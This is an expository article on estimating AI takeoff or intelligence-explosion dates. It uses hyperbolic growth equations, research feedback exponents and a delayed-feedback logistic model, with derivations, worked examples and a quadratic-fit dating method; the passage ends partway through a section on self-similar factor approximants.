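# Forecasting AI Takeoff Dates from Early Data with Finite-Time Singularity Models and Delayed Feedback

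## What is a finite-time singularity, and why might AI progress have one?

A finite-time singularity, or blow-up, occurs when the solution of a growth equation becomes infinite at a definite time, called the critical date. This happens if growth speeds up quickly enough as the growing quantity gets larger. Such equations have appeared in models of world population since at least 1960, and more recently in models of AI systems that do AI research.

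The critical date follows from the equation's parameters, and early data carry some information about those parameters, so one might use such an equation for forecasting. In 2014 Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette proposed a way to estimate the date from early growth, using a model with delayed feedback that they built for populations, firms and markets. Their paper does not mention AI, so using it to date an AI takeoff, roughly a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, relies on an analogy. How well the analogy holds depends on some simpler equations without delayed feedback.

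### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let $x$ be the growing quantity and $x'$ the speed at which it grows. In exponential growth, the speed is proportional to the size, $x' = kx$. The growth rate $g = x'/x$ then stays at $k$, and each doubling takes the same time, $\ln 2 / k$. $x$ never becomes infinite, because that would take infinitely many doublings of equal length.

Now raise the exponent a little above 1:

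$$x' = k x^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

The growth rate is now $g = k x^{\varepsilon}$, which rises as $x$ rises. To find out how long $x$ takes to reach infinity, note that it crosses a small step $dx$ in a time $dx/x'$, and add up the steps from the starting value $x_0$:

$$t_c = \int_{x_0}^{\infty} \frac{dx}{k x^{1+\varepsilon}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon k x_0^{\varepsilon}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon g},$$

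where $g$ is the growth rate at the start. The sum is finite. Two numbers, the current growth rate and $\varepsilon$, fix the critical date completely. The solution is $x = x_0 (1 - t/t_c)^{-1/\varepsilon}$, a power of one over the remaining time, and this is hyperbolic growth.

Counting doublings gives the same result. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\varepsilon}$, so the next doubling takes only $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times as long. The doubling times form a geometric series with a ratio below 1, so their sum is finite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) retells an example from Ray Solomonoff's 1985 work, in which $\varepsilon = 1$. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. Once speeds double, the researchers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling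 takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

### Acceleration without a singularity

It would be natural to conclude that growth with ever shorter doublings must end in a singularity. It need not. For a general equation $x' = f(x)$, with $f$ positive from the starting value upwards, the time to infinity is

$$\int_{x_0}^{\infty} \frac{dx}{f(x)},$$

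and there is a singularity exactly when this integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

The standard counterexample is $x' = x \log x$. Its growth rate, $\log x$, rises without limit, so $x$ eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of $1/(x \log x)$ is $\log \log x$, which also grows without limit, so $x$ never reaches infinity in finite time. Starting from $x = 2$, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. The $n$th doubling takes roughly $1/n$ units, and the sum of these times is infinite. The solution is $x = x_0^{e^t}$, which is called double-exponential growth because the logarithm of $x$ itself grows exponentially. If the logarithm is squared, giving $x' = x (\log x)^2$, there is a singularity again.

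Ord also gives a simpler example of accelerating growth without a singularity. Suppose some measure of intelligence grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as $e^{0.05 t^2}$, with $t$ in months. This is finite at every date, though many readers of the economic literature would take it for hyperbolic growth. Ord also points out that the integral runs to infinity, so whether it converges depends on how $f$ behaves at levels of $x$ that nobody has measured. A finite set of observations can therefore show whether the integral converges only if we assume a form for $f$.

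The test also has a weaker, one-sided version. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that a singularity follows if capability always grows at least as fast as some power law in its current level, with an exponent above 1. The critical date of that power law, $1/(\varepsilon g)$ in the notation above, is then an upper bound on the true date. Growing that fast at all times is a strong condition, though, because real growth usually runs into limits.

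Logistic growth is the textbook way to write that down:

$$x' = kx\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right).$$

While $x$ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As $x$ approaches the carrying capacity $K$, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The curve is S-shaped and steepest at $x = K/2$. In ecology, $K$ represents the food or space available to a population. If $K$ is fixed, a solution that starts below $K$ stays below it, so it cannot have a singularity. The 2014 model can have one because its carrying capacity depends on the past value of $x$, so growth can raise its own limit.

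### The research feedback equation

The usual argument for hyperbolic growth in AI starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let $E$ be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then, apart from a constant,

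$$A' = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{A'}{A} = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures the return to having more researchers at one time, so doubling $E$ multiplies the growth rate of software quality by $2^{\lambda}$. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so doubling $A$ with the same researchers divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. Their ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the returns ratio, is the number of doublings of software quality that one doubling of research effort eventually produces.

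With human researchers, $E$ depends on hiring and has little to do with $A$. If AI systems do all the research, the two move together. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so $E$ is proportional to $A$, and the equation becomes

$$A' = c A^{1 + \lambda - \beta}.$$

This is the hyperbolic equation with $\varepsilon = \lambda - \beta = \beta(r - 1)$. Progress reaches a singularity if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if $r$ is below 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

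In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average estimates from three fields of AI and get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. Doubling the number of researchers therefore multiplies the growth rate by about 2.6, and doubling software quality roughly halves it. With full automation both happen together, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They take the present doubling time of software efficiency to be 4.5 months, a growth rate of 0.154 per month. With $\varepsilon = 0.39$, the critical date is then $1/(0.39 \times 0.154)$, or 16.65 months away.

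That figure appears in Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, which also shows how much the critical date depends on what "doubling time" means. If 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the start, the first doubling takes 3.94 months, because growth speeds up along the way. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the critical date moves out to 19.00 months, more than two months later, even before accounting for uncertainty in the data. The paper presents these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

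The count of months also starts only when AI does all the research. AI had not reached that point by August 2026, when it completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, according to company figures reported by Chan and colleagues.

There are larger doubts about the exponents. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the parameter's usual meaning. Ord takes $\lambda$ to be at most 1, since people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ stays at 1.01, there is no singularity. But changing $\lambda$ alone is probably too harsh, because when software quality and effort have both grown steadily, the equation determines only the ratio of the exponents, $r$. If $r$ stays at 1.39 and $\lambda$ is 1,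 then $\beta$ is 0.72, $\varepsilon$ is 0.28, and the critical date is at 23 months. So $r$ determines whether there is a singularity, but the date also depends on $\beta$, which cannot be inferred from steady growth.

The value of $r$ is also uncertain. The estimates behind the average come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which mostly used counts of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. With $\beta$ held at 1.01, increasing $r$ across that range moves the critical date from 32 months to 7. Two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, where there is no critical date. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, put most weight on the chess program Stockfish,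 whose developers log every test and every gain in strength. It estimated $r$ for Stockfish at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

Ho and Whitfill are themselves sceptical of the equation's treatment of research as pure labour. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better software does not add chips. A simple adjustment that gives experiments about two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third divides the effective value of $r$ by three, which brings all their estimates below 1. The severity of this bottleneck depends on whether research labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that it can in their baseline model, but not in a version where the relevant experiments are those at the scale of the largest AI models. In that version, a software-only singularity looks quite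 unlikely, whatever $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are.

Wider feedback loops can make up for some of this. Capital helps to produce ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more capital. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) gives a proof, written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro at Jones's prompting, that such a pair can blow up even though each half has diminishing returns. The product of the two feedback strengths must exceed 1. Wear and tear does not prevent the blow-up, because that loss grows only in proportion to the capital, while the gain grows faster. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar threshold for a network of research sectors that feed one another. But these loops include factories and power plants, so they probably run more slowly than a software loop.

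The power law itself is a convenience. Ord describes how $A' = kA \log A$ could arise instead, if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows only with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. The table compares three curves that start at 1 with the same growth rate of 0.154 per month. The two accelerating curves also start with the same acceleration, which is implied by $\varepsilon = 0.39$.

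| Months from start | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 15 | 26 |
| 15 | 10 | 43 | 377 |
| 24 | 40 | about 3,900 | none (infinite at 16.65) |

After six months, more than a third of the way to the supposed singularity, the two accelerating curves differ by about 3%, and few measures of AI progress are precise enough to detect a difference that small.

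### What the singularity stands for

Modellers of AI research generally don't expect anything to become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. Ord suggests treating $t_c$ as physicists often treat the singularities in their own models, as a sign that the model must break down because some process left out of the equation has to take over before then. Chan and colleagues interpret their equation the same way, noting that some problems must be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. In a thought experiment by Ho and Whitfill, the equation gives unlimited progress at once for an unlimited number of brilliant researchers, even though those researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Similarly, a well-known 1960 model of world population put its singularity at 13 November 2026, and Li and colleagues note that the population was still finite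 a month before that date.

The equation can still be useful. An exponential describes the early spread of an epidemic well, although it must fail later. Ord argues that a hyperbola could likewise hold for a short time over a very large range of capability, which would make it a good model. Some quantities can also become infinite without anything strange happening. For example, a system's mean time between failures goes to infinity when the system stops making mistakes on a given kind of task, which is an achievement but possible.

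A takeoff does not require any quantity to become infinite. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, treat disagreement about takeoff as disagreement about how fast capabilities improve. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a speed-up that packs years of advances into months or less. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines takeoff as the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes about a year and a half at full speed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly argues that the economy as a whole could accelerate strongly even though infinite output is physically impossible.

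In the hyperbolic equation, such finite thresholds fall close together near the critical date. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after 90% of the time to $t_c$, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. With the numbers above, this happens around month 15, or month 17 if the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months. By then, software quality has risen about 370-fold. If the equation holds that long, the critical date is a reasonable estimate of the takeoff date, though a month or two late.

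The formula's answer of 16.65 months assumes that the same growth pattern holds until then. Suppose instead that software quality has a ceiling at a hundred times its starting level. The growth rate then never exceeds about six times its starting value, and it begins to fall before month 14. Early data could look almost exactly the same with or without the ceiling, and the formula would give 16.65 months in both cases.

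Ord himself expects automation to shorten each round of research until the rounds cannot get any shorter. Growth would accelerate during that phase, then settle into a new and much faster exponential, and later level off. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, which Ord regards as dangerous enough. That speed-up would count as a takeoff on most of these definitions, though its growth equation would have no critical date.

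## How does the delayed-feedback logistic model work, and when does it blow up?

A logistic equation can blow up only if the term that normally slows growth can also speed it up. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette built such an equation in stages between 2009 and 2014. In it, a population changes its own carrying capacity after a delay, and cooperation between its members can outweigh competition.

### Where the delay goes

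In the logistic equation, which Verhulst published in 1838, the limiting factor $1 - N/K$ responds at once to the present population $N$. In 1948 Hutchinson suggested that the response might lag. With $r$ for the growth rate of a small population, this gives

$$N'(t) = rN(t)\left(1 - \frac{N(t-\tau)}{K}\right).$$

In this model, crowding slows growth only after a delay $\tau$, so the population can overshoot $K$, shrink below it and overshoot again. Díaz, Hasík and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian*, recount the proof that every positive solution settles at $K$ if $r\tau$ is at most $\pi/2$, about 1.57, and that lasting oscillations exist above that threshold. For a population growing at 10% a year, the threshold is a delay of about 16 years. The full proof took more than sixty years, and one part of it used 78 days of processor time.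 Even simple delay equations are hard to analyze, so most results about the later models come from numerical solutions.

Hutchinson's equation cannot have a singularity. The past population is never negative, so the bracket never exceeds 1, and $N$ never grows faster than an exponential with rate $r$.

Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, put the delay somewhere else. In their model individuals affect one another immediately, but the carrying capacity responds late:

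$$N'(t) = \gamma N(t) - \frac{C N^2(t)}{K(t)}, \qquad K(t) = A + B N(t-\tau).$$

Here $\gamma$ is births minus deaths, or gains minus losses if $N$ is the size of a firm. $C$ is the strength of competition minus the strength of cooperation. $A$ is the natural capacity, and $BN(t-\tau)$ is what the population has added to it or destroyed. Better farming raises the number of people that land can feed, deforestation lowers it, and both effects take time.

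Yukalov and colleagues designed the model to describe growth in steps separated by long standstills, which the older equations do not produce. They pointed to published graphs, including ones of urban population and energy use, that resemble the model's stepped curves, but they left quantitative comparison for later.

The model has more constants than it needs. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2012), in *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity*, removed some of them by measuring the population in units of $A|\gamma/C|$ and time in units of $1/|\gamma|$. This leaves

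$$x'(t) = s_1 x(t) - s_2 \frac{x^2(t)}{1 + b\,x(t-\tau)},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the signs of $\gamma$ and $C$, each either 1 or −1, and $b = B|\gamma/C|$ is the feedback parameter. The level $x = 1$ also has a meaning. If the population had no effect on its capacity, the two terms on the right would be equally large there.

### Replacing the linear capacity

The equation divides by the capacity, $1 + b\,x(t-\tau)$. If $b$ is negative, the capacity reaches zero when the past population reaches $1/|b|$. Beyond that point the capacity is negative, and the competition term adds to growth. For example, one of the 2009 cases, in the newer units, has $s_1 = s_2 = 1$, $x_0 = 1$ and $b = -1.5$. The capacity starts at −0.5, so the competition term adds $2x^2$. With a long enough delay, $x$ becomes infinite at time $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. In other cases the capacity starts positive and falls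 to zero, and the population dies out at a definite date.

In 2012 Yukalov and colleagues gave these singularities an economic interpretation, in which negative capacity is debt. In their account, a firm or country grows quickly on borrowed resources until its lenders lose trust, and it crashes before the critical date. *Population Dynamics with Nonlinear Delayed Carrying Capacity* (Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette, 2014) still allows this interpretation in finance, but says that elsewhere the singularities seem to be mathematical artefacts. It also notes that a linear capacity assumes the population affects its surroundings only weakly, so the linear form is unreliable where capacity reaches zero.

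They wanted a capacity that stays positive, and they wanted a reason for choosing one formula over another. So they treated $1 + bx$ as the beginning of an unknown series, $1 + b_1 x + b_2 x^2 + \dots$, and looked for a sensible value for the whole sum. The usual tool, a ratio of two polynomials called a Padé approximant, often brings in zeros and infinities of its own. They used a method that Yukalov had developed in the 1990s instead. It treats the series as the path of a moving system and takes the point where the path comes to rest as the sum. With the added requirement that the result be positive, the method gives $e^{bx}$, and the model becomes

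$$x'(t) = s_1 x(t) - s_2\, x^2(t)\, e^{-b\,x(t-\tau)}, \qquad x(t) = x_0 \text{ for } t \le 0.$$

The two versions differ only in the formula for the population's capacity, and they nearly agree when $bx$ is small. For $x_0 = 1$ and $b = -1.5$, however, changing the formula removes the singularity at 0.405, and $x$ settles at about 0.48 whatever the delay.

The derivation makes the exponential less arbitrary, but the choice wasn't based on data, and other functions meet the same requirements. For negative $b$, for example, $1/(1 + |b|x)$ also stays positive, and its series expansion also begins with $1 + bx$.

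### Four combinations of signs

The sign $s_1$ is positive if the quantity would grow without interaction between its members (gain) and negative if it would shrink (loss). The sign $s_2$ is positive if competition outweighs cooperation. The combinations of the two signs give four versions of the model.

Gain with competition is the closest to the ordinary logistic equation. Under loss with competition, both terms reduce $x$, which falls to zero for every $b$, delay and starting value. Under gain with cooperation, both terms raise $x$. Under loss with cooperation, one term reduces $x$ and the other raises it, so the outcome depends on the starting value. With $b = -0.25$, for example, the threshold is a starting value of 0.816. A population that starts at 0.81 dies out, while one that starts at 1 becomes infinite at time 1.509 if the delay is at least that long.

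Only the two versions with cooperation can have a singularity. The exponential capacity is always positive, so if $s_2 = 1$ the second term can only subtract, and $x' \le x$. The solution then never exceeds $x_0 e^t$, which is finite at every date. With the linear capacity, this bound could fail because the capacity could change sign.

For gain with competition and $b \le 0$, Yukalov and colleagues prove the stronger result that $x$ stays below a fixed bound forever. Since $b$ is zero or negative, $e^{-b\,x(t-\tau)}$ is at least 1, so the competition term is at least $x^2$, which is at least $x$ when $x \ge 1$. This means $x$ cannot rise while it is at or above 1, so it never exceeds the larger of 1 and its starting value. If $b$ is strictly negative, every solution eventually stays at or below 1. The argument works for any finite delay because it only requires that past values of $x$ were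 not negative. If $b$ is positive, $x$ can grow without limit, but no faster than $e^t$.

So a forecaster who sets $s_2 = 1$ rules out a critical date before looking at any data. In the gain version, setting $s_2 = -1$ and $b \le 0$ guarantees a critical date, because then $x' \ge x + x^2$ and $x$ becomes infinite no later than time $\ln(1 + 1/x_0)$.

During the first delay period, a growth rate that is both positive and rising implies $s_2 = -1$, because the rate in that period is $s_1 - s_2\, x e^{-bx_0}$. Later, a competitive population can also have a positive, rising growth rate. When it starts a new step, its capacity has just jumped above its current size, and its growth rate can climb from almost 0 to almost 1. Someone who began measuring at that moment would see strong acceleration in a model that cannot blow up.

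### The first delay period, solved exactly

From time 0 to $\tau$, the past value $x(t-\tau)$ is simply $x_0$. The exponential is then a constant, $h = e^{-bx_0}$, and the version with gain and cooperation becomes

$$x' = x + h x^2.$$

To solve it, let $u = 1/x$. Then $u' = -x'/x^2 = -u - h$, which is a linear equation, and its solution is

$$u(t) = \left(\frac{1}{x_0} + h\right)e^{-t} - h.$$

$x$ becomes infinite when $u$ reaches zero. This happens when $e^t = 1 + 1/(h x_0)$, so the critical time is

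$$t_c = \ln\left(1 + \frac{e^{b x_0}}{x_0}\right).$$

The formula holds if the delay is at least $t_c$. If the delay is shorter, the feedback starts to change before the singularity. The date then shifts and has to be found numerically, or, if $b$ is positive, the singularity may not occur at all.

With $x_0 = 2$ and $b = -0.1$, the critical time is 0.343. With $x_0 = 2$ and $b = 5$, it is 9.307, and the condition on the delay is hard to meet because growth at the basic rate alone would multiply $x$ by about 11,000 in that time, before the first change in feedback takes effect.

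The corresponding result for loss with cooperation is $t_c = -\ln(1 - e^{bx_0}/x_0)$, which exists only if $x_0 > e^{bx_0}$. Otherwise the population doesn't grow during the first delay period.

For gain with cooperation, the critical time is $t_c = \ln(1 + 1/q)$, where $q = x_0 e^{-bx_0}$ is the initial ratio of the cooperative term to the basic growth term. The critical time is 0.693 if the two terms start out equal and 2.40 if the cooperative term starts at a tenth of the basic growth term.

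The model's distinctive feature, delayed feedback, has almost no role in this calculation. The singularity comes from the $x^2$ term, which acts without delay. The parameter $b$ only sets the size of a constant, and every delay longer than $t_c$ gives exactly the same curve, so measurements from this period cannot determine the delay. They cannot determine $b$ either, because the equation in the original units is $N' = \gamma N + cN^2$, and even perfect data would determine only $\gamma$ and $c$.

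The choice of capacity function still affects any date calculated from assumed values of $b$ and $x_0$. With $x_0 = 1$ and $b = -1$, the exponential gives a critical time of 0.313, while $1/(1 + |b|x)$ gives 0.405, about 29% later.

### Behaviour without a singularity

Most of the model's other regimes occur under gain with competition. There, growth stops when the population equals its capacity, $x = e^{bx}$. For negative $b$, this happens at one level, below 1. For $b$ between 0 and $1/e$ (about 0.37), there are two such levels, and the population moves towards the lower one and away from the upper one. For larger $b$, there are none. The examples in the table use parameter values from Yukalov and colleagues, except for the delay in the last row, which is well inside the range where they find growth without a singularity.

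| Behaviour | Signs | $b$ | $\tau$ | $x_0$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited growth in steps | gain, competition | 1 | 20 | 1 | first plateaus near 2.7, 15 and 3.8 million |
| Convergence in steps | gain, competition | 0.25 | 20 | 1 | rises to 1.43 |
| Convergence with reversals | gain, competition | −0.25 | 20 | 2 | jumps below and above 0.816, then settles there |
| Damped oscillation | gain, competition | −3 | 8 | 1 | settles at 0.35 |
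| Lasting oscillation | gain, competition | −3 | 15 | 1 | never settles |
| Switching between plateaus | gain, competition | −10 | 100 | 0.1 | alternates between levels near 0 and 1 |
| Decay | loss, competition | 1 | 10 | 5 | falls to 0 |
| Convergence from below | loss, cooperation | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | rises to 5.94 |
| Smooth unlimited growth | gain, cooperation | 5 | 1 | 2 | finite at every date |

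The steps in the first row come from the delay. For 20 units of time the capacity stays at $e^1$, or 2.718, and the population fills it. The capacity then rises to $e^{2.718}$, about 15.15, and 20 units later to $e^{15.15}$, about 3.8 million. After that the capacity is so far above the population that the population never catches up, and growth is practically exponential.

The oscillations have the same cause. When $b$ is strongly negative, a large population destroys most of its future capacity, so it shrinks after the delay. After another delay, the capacity recovers and the population grows back. For $b = -3$, the oscillation dies out if the delay is below 8.85 and persists if it is longer.

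### What the symbols could stand for in AI research

The natural candidates for $x$ are quantities with a true zero, such as the efficiency of AI software or the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run. Many capability scores don't have a true zero. For example, Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures research capability by the average logarithm of the fall in cost of a fixed set of tasks, and sets today's level to zero. If that zero were used as $x_0$ in the 2014 equation, $x$ would never grow, so one would have to undo the logarithm first.

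Gain ($s_1 = 1$) could represent the progress that human researchers make without help from AI. Cooperation ($s_2 = -1$) could represent AI's contribution to its own improvement. The number $q$ would then be the ratio of AI-driven to human-driven progress at the start.

Suppose that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, and that the delay is long enough for the exact formula to apply. If AI contributes as much as humans do ($q = 1$), the critical date is 9 months away. If AI adds 10% to human progress, the date is 17 months away, and if it adds 1%, 30 months. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the present growth rate is not enough to predict the date. We also need to know either how much of that growth already comes from the feedback or how fast the growth rate is rising.

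The shape of the feedback is more questionable. In the 2014 model, doubling $x$ doubles AI's contribution to the growth rate, so close to the singularity growth follows the hyperbolic equation with $\varepsilon = 1$. The figures from Chan and colleagues imply $\varepsilon = 0.39$. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining when the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to technology is above 1, meaning that 1% more technology raises the speed of progress by more than 1% with outside inputs fixed. Past studies of software and AI algorithms did not find this without additional feedback loops. With gain and cooperation, the 2014 model's elasticity in the first delay period lies between 1 and 2 whatever the parameters, and a value close to 1 would put the critical date far away. A fit of this version therefore assumes acceleration and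 can only estimate how strong it is.

The delay $\tau$ would be the time it takes to train a better system, test it and put it to work on research. Ord expects many feedback loops of this kind to take months or years. But in the 2014 model, $\tau$ delays only the capacity, while the $x^2$ term responds immediately. Ord and Li et al. both find that a fixed delay on the whole feedback rules out a singularity in their models. The singularity in the 2014 model therefore comes from an immediate effect, although AI systems mostly have to be built and deployed before they can speed up research.

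Burtsev's equation is an example of how a model could fit AI development more closely. It also contains an exponential of past capability, but the exponential multiplies the entire rate of progress, so all of the feedback is delayed. A separate factor makes progress harder as capability approaches the research frontier.

One could defend the immediate $x^2$ term as an approximation to the fastest loops. For example, Ord mentions AI systems that modify their own harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools, and such a change might improve capability within days. $\tau$ could then stand for slower loops that involve new chips or training runs. The approximation would be good as long as capability takes much longer to double than the fast loop takes to complete. It must fail near the critical date, because the model's doubling times shrink to zero and the loop's duration does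 not.

The parameter $b$ is the most awkward part of the model to interpret. A larger carrying capacity speeds growth under competition but slows it under cooperation, because the capacity is in the denominator of a term that cooperation adds to growth instead of subtracting. If past AI progress makes today's feedback stronger, for example through better research tools, $b$ has to be negative, which Yukalov and colleagues call the destructive case. A positive $b$ would suit effects that weaken the feedback, such as ideas getting harder to find.

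The effect is also extremely large. With $b = -1$, increasing past $x$ from 1 to 10 multiplies the cooperative term by about 8,100, on top of any direct effect of the larger $x$. The research feedback equation uses powers of capability, which grow far more slowly. A single $b$ also has to combine three influences that Burtsev treats separately: how much better AI could help research, how much of that help survives the development process, and how quickly further progress gets harder.

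Another problem is that the model holds $x$ at $x_0$ for all times before the start, although AI capability was already growing before any start date one might choose. With real history, the feedback during the first delay period would reflect values below $x_0$. For negative $b$, this makes the cooperative term weaker than in the exact formula, so the singularity comes later.

Finally, the model's signs and parameters are fixed. Yukalov and colleagues justified this in 2012 by assuming that the observation period is shorter than the time a population's characteristics take to change. AI research may not meet that condition, because AI's share of the work has been changing quickly. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent running time per human workday in its research organisation, though they note that such counts do not measure effective research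 labour.

The sign $s_2$ could also change, since it comes from the difference between cooperation and competition. Yukalov and colleagues expect competition to take over when a cooperating population grows too large. In AI, this might happen through a shortage of chips for experiments, which would matter more as the number of AI researchers rises. If the shortage made $s_2$ positive before the critical date, growth would stay finite, even if all the data up to then fitted the singular curve.

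## How does a quadratic fit to early growth give a date, and how accurate is it?

To calculate the critical date of the delayed model, a forecaster needs its signs, its feedback parameter and the strength of the feedback at the start, but usually has only a short record of $x$. Yukalov and colleagues therefore proposed fitting a quadratic to the early record, then extending it with a simple formula that can become infinite. They tested this method on their own model and reported dates that were always too late, with errors of 14% to 64%.

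### From three coefficients to a date

Suppose the early record follows

$$x(t) \approx x_0 + c_1 t + c_2 t^2.$$

A quadratic is finite at every date, so it has no critical date of its own. The method replaces it with

$$x^*(t) = x_0(1 + At)^n$$

and chooses $A$ and $n$ so that both curves start with the same level, slope and curvature. Expanding the second curve in powers of $t$ gives $x_0 + x_0 nA\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}x_0 n(n-1)A^2t^2 + \dots$, so the match requires

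$$nA = \frac{c_1}{x_0}, \qquad (n-1)A = \frac{2c_2}{c_1}.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $A = c_1/x_0 - 2c_2/c_1$. If $x$ is growing and $A$ is negative, $n$ is negative too. The bracket $1 + At$ then shrinks to zero at $t = -1/A$, and $x^*$ becomes infinite. The quadratic estimate is therefore

$$t_{\text{est}} = -\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{2c_2/c_1 - c_1/x_0}.$$

For example, suppose a quantity starts at 100 and at first rises by 10 a month, so the quadratic is $100 + 10t + c_2t^2$, with $t$ in months. If $c_2$ is 0.8, then $A = 0.1 - 0.16 = -0.06$, and the predicted date is 16.7 months away. If $c_2$ is 0.6, the date is 50 months away. If $c_2$ is 0.5, the fit gives no date, because $100 + 10t + 0.5t^2$ matches the start of steady exponential growth at 10% a month. After six months, the three quadratics equal about 189, 182 and 178.

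So upward curvature is not enough, since exponentials curve upwards as well. What matters is whether the growth rate is rising. At the start, the growth rate is $g = c_1/x_0$, and it rises at the speed $g' = 2c_2/x_0 - (c_1/x_0)^2$. Dividing one by the other gives the same estimate in a simpler form:

$$t_{\text{est}} = \frac{g}{g'}.$$

In the first example, the growth rate is 10% a month and rises by 0.6 percentage points a month, and 10/0.6 is 16.7.

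$t_{\text{est}}$ is also how long the doubling time, $\ln 2/g$, would take to reach zero if it kept falling at its current rate. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, and AI doing all the research, the doubling time of software efficiency starts at 4.5 months and falls by about 0.27 months every month. It reaches zero after 16.65 months, the critical date found earlier. *Towards Landslide Predictions* uses a similar method, fitting a polynomial to the inverse of the speed at which a slope is sliding.

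### True dates and false ones

For purely hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls in a straight line, so the estimate is exact whenever one makes it. For exponential growth, the doubling time is constant, so the line never reaches zero and there is no date. In the formula, $A$ goes to zero while $nA$ stays equal to $g$, which turns $(1 + At)^n$ into $e^{gt}$. Ordinary logistic growth also gives no date, because its growth rate is falling and $A$ is therefore positive.

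Most growth is none of these, so the straight line is usually only a tangent to a curve. Let $\varepsilon = g'/g^2$, the rate at which $1/g$ is falling. In the equation $x' = kx^{1+\varepsilon}$, this is the constant $\varepsilon$ in the exponent. The quadratic estimate is the earlier formula $1/(\varepsilon g)$, with $\varepsilon$ measured at a single moment instead of assumed. The singularity comes before the estimated date if $\varepsilon$ later rises, and after it or not at all if $\varepsilon$ falls.

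In double-exponential growth, the estimated singularity always stays the same distance ahead, because the growth rate $g$ rises exponentially and $g/g'$ is therefore constant. For the double-exponential curve tabulated earlier, the quadratic fit puts the singularity 16.65 months away at the start and still 16.65 months away a year later. In Ord's example, where monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% to 30%, $g/g'$ is roughly the time already elapsed, so the estimated date moves from month 24 to month 48 between months 12 and 24.

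Unlike a single estimate, repeated estimates made as new data come in would reveal both cases, because the estimated calendar date stays the same if growth is truly hyperbolic.

Yukalov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula sometimes gives a date for growth that is unlimited but never singular. It can also give a date when the solution is bounded, although they say it gives none. Under loss with cooperation, with $b = 0.3$, $x_0 = 2$ and a delay of 0.1, $x$ settles at 5.94, yet the formula puts a singularity at time 2.28. Under gain with competition, a bounded solution gives no date if measurement begins at time zero, but it can give one if measurement begins later. With $b = 0.25$ and a delay of 20, for example, $x$ climbs to 1.43 in steps. When the second step begins, the growth rate is rising from almost zero, so $g/g'$ is small and positive. The formula then gives an imminent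 singularity, although $x$ has only about 11% left to grow.

### An old method under a new name

The curve $x_0(1 + At)^n$ is the simplest member of a family called self-similar factor approximants. Gluzman, Yukalov and Sornette introduced the family in *Self-Similar Factor Approximants* (2003) for physics problems where theory supplies only the first few terms of a series. They write the known polynomial as a product of linear factors, replace each factor with a power $(1 + A_i t)^{n_i}$, and choose all the $A_i$ and $n_i$ so that the product reproduces the known terms. Each factor has two unknowns, so it requires two known coefficients besides the starting level $x_0$.

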